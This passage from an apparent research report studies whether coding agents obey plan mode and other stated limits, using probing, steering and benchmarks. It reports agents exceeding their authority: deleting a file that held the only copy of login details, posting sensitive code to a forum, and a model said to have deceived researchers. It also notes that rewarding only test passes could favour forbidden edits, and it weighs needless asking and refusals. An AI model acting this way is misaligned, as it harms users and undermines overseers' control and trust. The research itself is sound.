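While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. These lists are called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on them, leaving the model itself unchanged. For plan mode, it would compute

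p(plan) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe works on sessions it was not trained on, the activations contain information from which the mode can be worked out by weighted addition.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers decode what a person is perceiving or thinking about from brain scans. Scanners average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, but researchers can record every activation in a model exactly.

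In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's response would comply with an instruction. The probes worked on new tasks but were close to chance on new types of instruction, and the signal they detected was linked to how the prompt was phrased. This is evidence against a general internal marker of obedience that would also cover plan mode.

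Other researchers have probed models for a message's role, which matters here because a harness usually announces the mode in a message that has a role. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes probes for Qwen and Gemma models, trained on 630 documents whose text stayed the same while the role changed between system, user, assistant and tool, so the probe had to rely on the role itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes of this kind and found that a model can internally represent text as coming from a different role than its tag indicates.

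No published study appears to have probed an agent specifically for its operating mode. The closest work is a preliminary experiment in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probed for a hidden task state at the token where an agent chose its action.

Anyone who probes a model for its current mode will have to rule out trivial explanations, such as the probe detecting the words "plan mode" or a change in layout that comes with them. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem in its title. In the file-lock task, probes on Qwen3-8B recovered the state of the locks with 79 percent balanced accuracy, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 77 percent. One safeguard would be to put the same two announcements in every session and vary only their order, so that word counts can't distinguish the modes.

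### Readable is not the same as used

A probe can find a signal that plays no part in the model's choice. Similarly, a mechanic can tell how hard an engine is working from the temperature of the exhaust pipe, but heating the pipe will not make the car go faster. To test whether a signal affects the choice, researchers change the signal and see whether the model acts differently.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, did this with instructions about format, length and wording. They ran the same requests with and without an instruction, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and averaged the differences:

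v = (1/N) Σ (x⁺ᵢ − xᵢ)

Here x⁺ᵢ comes from request i with the instruction and xᵢ from the same request without it. The researchers then scaled this vector and added it to the model's activations while it answered new requests that contained no instruction. Compliance with format instructions rose from about 10 percent to about 30 percent across four small models. The vector therefore carries something the models use, though written instructions worked much better, with 60 to 90 percent compliance.

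Prohibitions behaved differently. When Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions not to use a certain word, adding it made the word more likely. To suppress the word, they had to build a vector for including it and subtract that vector. A vector extracted from "do not edit any files" might similarly represent mostly editing, and a researcher who found it with a probe could mistake it for a representation of the ban.

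Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used both probing and steering in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, style and content, with one instruction in the system prompt and the other from the user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of these conflicts, but a probe could predict which instruction the model would follow, before it wrote anything, with 97 percent balanced accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which instruction was in the system prompt reached 80 percent.

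The 97 percent result shows that the probe picked up the coming outcome, but not that the model represented the system prompt as the instruction that should take priority. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues note, a model that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another must encode the difference somewhere.

The direction that best separated the two outcomes was nearly useless for steering the model. On four of the conflicts, steering along it raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2 to 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along an average of four other probe directions raised compliance to 53.0 percent.

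A model may fail to use even a correct and explicit statement of the facts. In one condition, Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of every lock directly before the agent's command. Qwen3-8B could then tell locked files from unlocked ones perfectly when asked. Without reasoning, it still broke the rule in 32 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file, down from 49 percent without the table. Because it also attempted more moves with the table, total violations rose from 21 to 32. With its own reasoning instead of the table, the rate was 6 percent. In this experiment, the model came close to satisfying three of the four senses of knowing but still often broke the rule.

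### Does a model have a mode at all?

These gaps would be less surprising if a model had no mode to begin with. The argument for that view runs as follows:

1. Switching modes changes nothing in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training.
2. The mode stored in the harness reaches the model only through its input.
3. Nothing passes from one step to the next except through that input.
4. The model therefore has only text about a mode, and must infer the mode afresh at each step.

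The claim about weights holds for the agents described so far. Kumar and colleagues gave planning and acting to separate agents, but those agents differed only in their instructions and tools. A company could train a separate model for planning, and the choice of model would then be a mode.

The claim about input is also true of current designs, if "input" includes tool lists and error messages as well as mode instructions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) calls state "owned" when a module outside the prompt holds and updates it, and "text-borne" when the prompt is its only record. In these terms, the harness owns the mode, and the model's information about it is text-borne. Steering could change that, since a harness could add a plan-mode vector to the model's activations while plan mode was on. The model would then be in a different internal condition without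 having read anything about the mode.

An obvious objection to the claim that nothing else passes between steps is that model providers cache the model's internal states and reuse them between requests. The cache holds intermediate results for every token, known as keys and values, and the model might seem to carry its mode forward in them.

The text of a session determines everything in the model's key-value cache. According to *Prompt Cache* (2023), using the cache does not affect accuracy in most language models, because the result at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) supports this by reconstructing the keys and values from the model's other activations. If the server deleted the cache and processed the whole session again, it would recover the same states, apart from small rounding differences. So a mode change that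 never reached the text would not be in the cache either.

The objection does weaken the word "afresh", because the model need not interpret the mode instruction from scratch at every step. Later tokens can draw on the work it did when it first processed the instruction. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) discusses evidence that activations at one position store information that the model uses at later ones. It examines whether the model computes this information for later use or produces it as a by-product, but later tokens benefit in either case.

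This reuse has a drawback when the mode changes. *CSR* (2026) explains that later tokens do not alter the stored states of earlier ones. When the text "plan mode is over" arrives, the states for "plan mode is on" remain unchanged, and the model has to reconcile the two whenever it acts. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, combine this kind of attention with a linear form that keeps a running summary. New text does modify that summary, but it still depends only on the text so far.

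An agent can also carry its conclusion forward by writing it down, but what it wrote can go out of date. In the file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi looked at cases where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes still in the prompt, but in only 10 with them removed. An agent's note that "we are in normal mode now" similarly goes out of date when the user switches back to plan mode.

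Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the same file had also been locked or unlocked earlier in the session, and the model reasoned its way to the wrong answer. In a rerun, errors fell from 26 to 13 when the researchers numbered the announcements and explained that each was a separate event. The model had every fact it needed in both conditions, and much of its difficulty was in working out which announcements later ones had superseded.

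The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that the model has no stored mode apart from the text and what it computes from the text. Some of that computation persists, and so do the notes the model writes. The argument also does not rule out a model behaving as if it had a mode. An agent meets Tesler's definition in practice if the text reliably makes "fix the test" produce a proposal in plan mode and an edit in normal mode. Whether the text does so reliably is a question about obedience, which no probe or self-report can settle.

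## How well agents obey a limit that is recent and clearly stated

An agent's obedience is easiest to judge just after it has read a clear limit, before a long session or a summary can interfere. If agents often cross the limit even then, repeating it later probably won't be enough. If they rarely do, most violations in long sessions must have another cause. The best evidence comes from tests that give agents ordinary, harmless tasks with a boundary they are able to cross.

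### Stating the scope and then removing it

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built a benchmark of requests where an agent could easily do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asks for a folder to be tidied that holds two pieces of trash, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the login details for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files when it was not told the scope of the task.

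The researchers count an action as overeager if the user has not authorized it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. Fixed rules, not a language model, check the record of each run for such actions. The researchers also ran three scripted behaviors through each scenario, from cautious to overeager, and kept the scenario only if the cautious one set off fewer of its traps. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios. About 7,500 runs cover four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and six models, but not every pairing of agent and model.

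A smaller set of 76 scenarios isolates the effect of stating the limit. Each scenario has two prompts, identical except that one includes a block headed "Scope of consent". The percentages are the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

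This is the same kind of swap that defines D, and it shows that stating the scope changed what the agents did. Qu and colleagues take this as a warning for test designers. Once a prompt states the scope, the test measures only whether an agent can follow a stated boundary, not whether it can work one out for itself. Users rarely list what is off limits, so such a test would make agents look much safer than they are in actual use.

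The implication for operating modes is nearly the reverse. A mode instruction states the scope, so the relevant rates are those in the column with the scope stated, and they are low.

However, the zero in that column comes from only 76 runs, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8 percent. Results from the small set also vary between batches of scenarios. MiniMax-M2.7's rate with the scope removed was 21.1 percent in one batch and 6.6 percent in another. The effect of removing the scope on Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in the 500-scenario benchmark, which also varies the prompt style, folder contents and other features.

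On the large benchmark, that combination crossed the boundary in 12.8 percent of runs overall. If the clearest and vaguest prompts differed by only 2.6 points, roughly one run in ten must have crossed it even when the prompt stated the scope. Some of those were probably false alarms, since a person who checked a sample of 50 runs found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were not violations. All of the false alarms in the sample came from one type of scenario. On this evidence, agents cross a stated limit in between none and a tenth of runs, depending heavily on the task.

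The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7 percent of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1 percent inside OpenHands. The three models that ran in all four agents were overeager in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs inside OpenHands and 5.4 to 27.7 percent inside the others. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' lower rates to its policy of asking before it continues. But the agents also differ in their system prompts and tools, and OpenHands had almost no advantage in a later benchmark.

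### Limits that a request only implies

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces that later benchmark, AuthorizationBench. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. Each task has a list, hidden from the agent, of actions the user did not authorize. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposed action on the list. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but has no authority to post there under the user's account. In the run the paper describes, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply, then reported the correct fix to the user.

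The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 percent, for GLM 5.3. The average was 18.1 percent in OpenHands and 19.7 and 19.6 percent in the other two harnesses.

This is the source of the press figure, reported in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), that agents overstep one time in five. The figure comes from tasks built around known temptations, so it doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. It also doesn't measure how often agents disobey stated limits, because the designers excluded any text that would have warned the agent against the forbidden action.

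Agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action would do direct harm. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when the action would cause a safety or privacy harm and in 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. The harmless cases matter for plan mode, where an unauthorized edit is often one the user would soon have approved, so a test that checks only for damage would miss it.

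In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 69 tasks from routine software maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach shared and live systems. The correct action for each task was the same in all 32 versions.

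In results from July 2026, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. Most of the damage came from unclear targets. When the request named one exact target, agents touched the wrong object or did too much in about 32 percent of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, this rose to 91 percent. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

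| Test | How the agent could learn the limit | Runs that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 76 scenarios in Claude Code | A statement of scope in the prompt | 0.0–3.9% |
| The same scenarios | By inference from the request | 15.8–21.1% |
| AuthorizationBench (Zhang and colleagues) | By inference, or by asking the user | 10.5–26.6% |
| Ji and colleagues | From wording that ranged from exact to vague | 27.0–46.3% |

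Only the first two rows use the same tasks, so only that comparison isolates the effect of stating the limit. The models differ too, since Ji and colleagues used smaller or older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5. They also ran every agent with confirmation prompts turned off.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Before releasing a model, developers also test whether it obeys restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers this separately from behavior in realistic work environments. Its restriction tests cover automatic review of the agent's actions, warnings, and a honeypot, which is bait that an obedient agent should leave alone.

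OpenAI has withheld a model partly because it did not stay in scope. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

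GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Its failure shows that an agent can become more capable without becoming more restrained. AuthorizationBench also found no correlation between the share of tasks completed and the rate of overstepping across its 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. But OpenAI's decision also rested on the model's dishonesty, and going beyond a task does not necessarily break a stated rule, so the episode is weak evidence of how often a current model would edit a file in plan mode.

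### Pressures that compete with a visible limit

Suppose that in the running example, with plan mode back on, the user writes "Fix the second test too." The mode instruction forbids edits, but this newer, more specific message seems to order one. Under OpenAI's rule for Codex, the agent treats the order as a request for a plan. Without such a rule, the agent has to decide which text to follow, and it may favor the user's message. The small model that Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied followed the user over the system prompt in most conflicts. Kruthof found that repeated requests led models to break constraints they could still recite.

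Zhang and colleagues include this conflict among 14 "situational triggers", the pressures that their tasks put on an agent. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a clash between a standing setting and a current request, or an old instruction that still seems to apply after circumstances have changed. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings. For example, someone without authority may describe a forbidden action as urgent or reasonable.

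Two of those pressures are especially relevant to plan mode: a tempting item just outside the task, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent that has explained that a function rounds too early has done nearly all the work of fixing it. It could make the edit with one more tool call, but the permitted route is to write a plan and wait.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under an ordinary, harmless pressure (23.5 percent of runs) than when somebody had planted a malicious instruction or a forged permission (17.6 percent). A possible reason is that a planted instruction can look suspicious, whereas a second broken test next to the first looks like part of the same job.

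Training may also push agents to exceed their authority. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for completed tasks favors acting over holding back, though they did not test this. In AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their authority in 19.1 percent of the runs in which they completed the task and 19.7 percent of those in which they did not. A reward based on completion alone would therefore not have discouraged overstepping.

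Training could reward an agent for disobeying plan mode. Every task in AuthorizationBench has a permitted way to finish, but an agent in plan mode has no permitted way to make a failing test pass. If a company trained a model only on whether the tests passed, the model would get full reward for a forbidden edit that made them pass and none for an excellent plan.

### Asking when there is no need

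An agent could avoid every violation by refusing to act or by asking permission for everything, so a low violation rate is good only if the agent still acts when it is free to. Needless asking defeats the purpose of handing over the work, though users in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated it a minor fault.

Ji and colleagues recorded both sides of the trade-off. In the table, a run is correct if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. In most of the remaining runs, the agent refused, did a dry run or gave an analysis without acting.

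| Agent and model | Correct | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |

DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked questions, and it had both the most correct runs and the most violations. Haiku 4.5 asked often and had fewer of both. But Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, with just as many violations and fewer correct runs.

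Many of these questions were sensible because most of the requests were vague. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2 percent of runs even when the request fully stated the action, but in three-quarters of those runs the wording still left some doubt about the target. The results show that asking has a downside, but not how much of the asking was unnecessary.

More cautious agents do not always complete fewer tasks. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark, OpenHands had the lowest rate of overeager actions and the highest task completion rate, 74.8 percent. But the results exclude OpenHands runs that timed out, and this may have improved its score.

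In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference may partly reflect which models and tasks prompt questions, although it remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, the first question came after the first unauthorized action.

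The simulated user in that benchmark also read every question and answered consistently, but real users get tired. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may be correct, but needless questions can lead users to expect to say yes, which makes them more likely to miss a request they should refuse.

### From one step to a whole session

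A rate per run also depends on how long the run is. If an agent has the same chance p of a violation at every step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.5 percent chance of violating the limit at each step, its chance of at least one violation over 100 steps is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Over 500 steps it is about 92 percent. To keep the risk for a 100-step session down to 1 percent, the chance per step would have to be about 0.01 percent, or one violation in 10,000 steps. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent was that reliable, a tester would need to watch about 30,000 independent steps without seeing a violation.

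Real steps are not independent, because they share a context, a task and a user. A more general formula is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pₜ is the chance of a violation at step t if the agent has obeyed at every step before it. This version always holds. The figure of 39 percent follows only if every pₜ is 0.5 percent, and there are good reasons to expect otherwise.

An agent is much more likely to disobey at some steps than at others. It has little reason to disobey while reading its fifth file, but a strong one when it has just found the bug. The risk also varies between sessions. Suppose nine sessions in ten carry no risk and the tenth carries a 5 percent risk at each step. The average risk per step is still 0.5 percent, but after 100 steps only about 10 percent of sessions contain a violation, because all the violations fall in the risky tenth.

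One violation can also lead to another. The record of a forbidden edit stays in the context as an example of how the session works. If that makes further forbidden edits more likely, the same total number of violations will again be concentrated in fewer sessions.

AuthorizationBench offers some evidence of this clustering, although between runs rather than steps. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. The agent finished the task without overstepping in 75.7 percent of individual runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, all three repeats would have succeeded about 43 percent of the time. They did so 63.6 percent of the time, because the failures were concentrated in particular pairings of task and agent.

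The simple formula overestimates the risk because of clustering, but it could underestimate it if obedience weakens as a session grows. Later values of pₜ would then be higher than early ones, so a rate measured over the first ten steps would be too low for the next ninety.

### Why good test results and frequent complaints can both be true

If violations cluster in certain kinds of work, most users may never see one, while a few see them every week and complain publicly. Heavy use can also produce many complaints even when violations are rare. If users ran a million plan-mode sessions a day and one in a thousand contained a forbidden edit, they would have a thousand incidents a day to post about, but a test of 76 scenarios would most likely find none.

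Tests are also shorter and simpler than real work. AuthorizationBench limits the agent to 35 turns and five minutes, while a coding session can run to hundreds of tool calls. In the test with a stated scope, the limit was part of the prompt and the agent had little else to read. Experiments on compaction have likewise found no violations while the rule remained in the context. Some complaints about plan mode may come from sessions in which the instruction was no longer in the context.

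Users and testers may also disagree about what counts as a clear limit. Someone who writes "have a look at the second test" may think they have ruled out an edit, and may later call the edit disobedience. In Qu and colleagues' terms, that is a request with the scope removed.

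## Why obedience fades while the instruction is still in the context

An agent can obey a mode instruction at step 5 and break it at step 50, even though the instruction is still in the context word for word. Researchers have two main explanations. The first is attention dilution, in which the instruction loses influence because it competes with more text as the session grows. The second is imitation, in which the model continues patterns already in the context, so the agent's earlier actions can outweigh the instruction.

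The difference matters when a user switches modes. Under dilution, an instruction is strongest just after the harness inserts it, but under imitation that may be the riskiest moment, because the history is full of actions the new mode forbids.

### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. For example, the tested copy might be told to reply in French and its partner to be joyful. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a fixed question, and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French instruction, the score was the probability that the answer was in French.

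In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also increasingly followed its partner's system prompt, which it had never received and could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues explained the results of this early experiment by fading attention, but the second finding also suggests imitation.

A model takes in earlier text through components called attention heads. For each new token, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from each token according to its weight. Li and colleagues tracked the share of one head's weight that went to the system prompt in LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model that had drifted. The share dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly level while the chatbot was writing. If the head had spread its weight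 evenly, the share would have fallen with every new token, whoever wrote it.

They then tried to reverse the decline with a method called split-softmax. If π is the share of attention on the system prompt, the method changes it to

π′ = πᵏ

where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other weights so that the total is still one. With k = 0.5, a share of 5 percent becomes about 22 percent. This made the chatbot follow its system prompt more consistently, at some cost to its score on a general knowledge test. The result shows that attention affects obedience, but not that falling attention caused the drift. Turning up a radio makes it easier to hear whether or not the signal has weakened.

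Newer models also follow instructions less as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), 11 models held 50-turn conversations under rules taken from real users' messages. When the user gave one rule at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by an average of 26 percent between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share fell by at most 12 percent. Some of the average decline may have occurred because the researchers deleted the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window.

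When the user replaced the rule with a new one, obedience returned to its first-turn level and then often fell faster than before. The recovery shows that the models could still follow rules after a long conversation. This is encouraging for operating modes, because a harness that announces a mode change also gives the model a new instruction.

### How a longer context dilutes an instruction

A simplified attention head shows how dilution could work. If a mode instruction has m tokens, each with a score advantage of a over n other tokens that all score the same, the instruction's share of the head's attention is

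m·eᵃ / (m·eᵃ + n)

With m = 100 and a = 3, the share is about 50 percent when there are 2,000 other tokens and about 5 percent when there are 35,000. This is only an illustration, because a real model has many heads and the other tokens do not all score the same.

A model can offset the dilution by scoring the instruction higher. In the example, raising the advantage from 3 to about 5.9 restores the share to 50 percent at 35,000 tokens. Some designs make the adjustment automatically. A method called Scalable-Softmax multiplies all scores by s·ln n, where s is a constant, so the share becomes

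m·nᵃˢ / (m·nᵃˢ + n)

If a·s is at least 1, the share no longer falls as the context grows.

Trained models can produce much larger score differences than the example needs. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the small model Pythia-160m. The gap was typically about 2 before training, and 17 or 18 in some early layers after it. A token with an advantage of 17 would outweigh 35,000 others combined. But the favoured token is often the first one in the context, which attracts attention without carrying much information, so attention shares don't reliably measure an instruction's influence.

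Xiang also measured influence more directly, by putting the same text after two different prompts and comparing the model's activations on that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At those rates, the difference after 1,000 tokens is 20 to 28 percent of what it was after 100.

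Xiang proved that, under certain conditions, this difference must eventually fall about as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. But for trained models, the bound becomes informative only at lengths far beyond those tested. The text after the prompts was also unrelated to them, so the models didn't need to keep using the prompts. An agent about to edit a file may therefore still be able to look back at a ban on edits, even though the trace faded under those conditions. Models in the studies by Kruthof and by Zhu and Yuan could usually restate the rule they were breaking.

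Two further results suggest that dilution is not the whole explanation. When Xiang increased the attention on an instruction as the conversation grew, the model tended to follow it better. But a constant increase of the same average size worked just as well, so the benefit did not depend on offsetting the conversation's growing length.

*DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers a model toward a concept at every token, so it does not depend on an instruction far back in the context. Its effect still weakened over a ten-turn conversation, and its overall score fell to 0.75 by the last turn. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Part of the fading may therefore come from a lack of training on long conversations.

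### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether the type of rule matters. In each of 4,416 trials across 12 models, an agent investigated a fault in a fictional web application. At turn 2, the agent read a file containing three requirements and five prohibitions for its replies. The user then asked several scripted questions and kept telling the agent to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against these rules.

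The trials had three arms, which differed only in the tools available to the agent. In the first, the agent had only the three tools it needed. The second added definitions for 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens of text. The third replaced these with padding: 20 equally complex definitions unrelated to cloud operations. Only two models ran in the third arm.

In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3 without the extra tools obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5 but only 33 percent at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that obedience to prohibitions fades while obedience to requirements persists.

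Results for individual rules are available for four models. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules in every trial without the extra tools, and broke a rule in two of 185 trials with them. Gamage could not establish why. The table shows the share of reports from the other three models that followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, without the extra tools.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron Super 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
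|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
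| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |

The pattern is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points, and the only other large fall was in Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks. In ten of the 15 combinations of prohibition and model, compliance was still at least 93 percent at turn 25. Compliance with requirements was not always high either, since Qwen usually left out the audit tag at both turns.

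The paper's most striking statistic, p < 10⁻³³ for Mistral, comes from a test of whether prohibitions fail more often than requirements overall. The test of whether compliance with prohibitions declines faster than compliance with requirements as the session grows gives a much weaker result, p = 0.04.

Gamage also proposes a measure called safe turn depth, the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50 percent:

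safe turn depth = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.5) / (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50 percent, t₂ is the next tested turn, and c₁ and c₂ are the compliance rates at those turns. Mistral obeyed the ban on bullet points in 53 percent of reports at turn 10 and 37 percent at turn 13, which gives a safe turn depth of about 10.6.

The name "safe turn depth" is misleading, because an agent at that depth already breaks the rule half the time. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Gamage reports a depth of 7.1 for Qwen, but that fits only the trials without extra tools. With the tools, Qwen obeyed the ban in 10 percent of reports at turn 5, so it had no safe depth in the range Gamage tested.

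Gamage recommends restating the prohibitions before an agent reaches this depth, and writes that this restores compliance. But none of the experiment's three arms restated them, so it did not test this claim.

### Whether volume or content does the damage

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution, which would explain the results of a statistical model of the trials. Failures rose with the number of tokens in the context, and the number of turns had no clear effect after controlling for tokens.

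The padding did less damage than the cloud-tool definitions, even though it was longer, at about 620 tokens per tool compared with 482. It reproduced 38 percent of the cloud tools' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. If only volume mattered, the padding should have done at least as much damage.

Dilution could still explain the result if tokens differ in their scores. The formula for a head's share gives all other tokens the same score, but text about cloud operations may score higher than padding because it seems relevant to the task. It would then take more attention from the rules than the same amount of padding. The comparison therefore counts against length alone as the explanation, but not against competition for attention. Gamage had no results for individual rules in Mistral or Qwen, so he could not check whether the same was true of their decline.

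Imitation could also explain the difference between requirements and bans. An agent that follows a requirement, such as including the incident number, leaves an example in every reply that it can copy in the next. An agent that obeys a ban on bullet points leaves nothing so visible to copy, but if it uses them once, that reply becomes an example of breaking the rule.

Gamage argues that copying cannot be the full explanation, because Nemotron would then have met its requirements from the start, and it did not. But Nemotron's compliance with all three requirements was far higher at turn 25 than at turn 5, which is roughly what copying would produce as examples accumulate. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replacing the agent's earlier replies with perfectly obedient ones and checking whether compliance still fell. Gamage leaves that test to future work.

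### From bullet points to plan mode

The experiment's results may not generalize to operating modes, for several reasons. The rules concerned the format of replies, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether obedience to limits with real consequences fades at the same rate. The agent also received the rules as the contents of a file, which normally carry less authority than a system prompt or a message from the harness. Many of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were already old in April 2026. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every length, so its failure rate could not rise.

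For plan mode, the differences between prohibitions may matter more than the average. The ban on "however" held almost everywhere, while the ban on bullet points failed in three of the four models. Bullet points suit a detailed incident report, and models use them by habit. Coding agents have a similarly strong habit of fixing bugs they find, so a ban on edits may be more like the ban on bullet points. But a company that sells an agent with a plan mode can train its model to respect that mode, whereas Gamage chose rules that safety training would not have covered.

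Modes consist mostly of prohibitions. The plan mode that Ronacher examined banned edits, commits and configuration changes, and required little beyond writing a plan and calling the exit tool. If agents do follow requirements for longer than prohibitions, an agent could keep writing tidy plans after it had stopped obeying the ban on edits. Requiring it to begin each message with "plan mode is on" would have the same problem, because it could keep writing the label after it had stopped obeying the restriction. In Gamage's trials, Mistral opened its reports with the required status label but used banned bullet points in the same reports.

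### Imitating the session so far

Stronger evidence for imitation comes from experiments that change the history but keep the instruction the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a lasting goal, to minimise emissions, but told it to pursue profit first. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a certain size and then return to the lasting goal. This resembles a mode change in which all the instructions were in the context from the start.

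Most agents drifted further from the lasting goal after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the goal almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep polluting stocks they already owned than to buy new ones.

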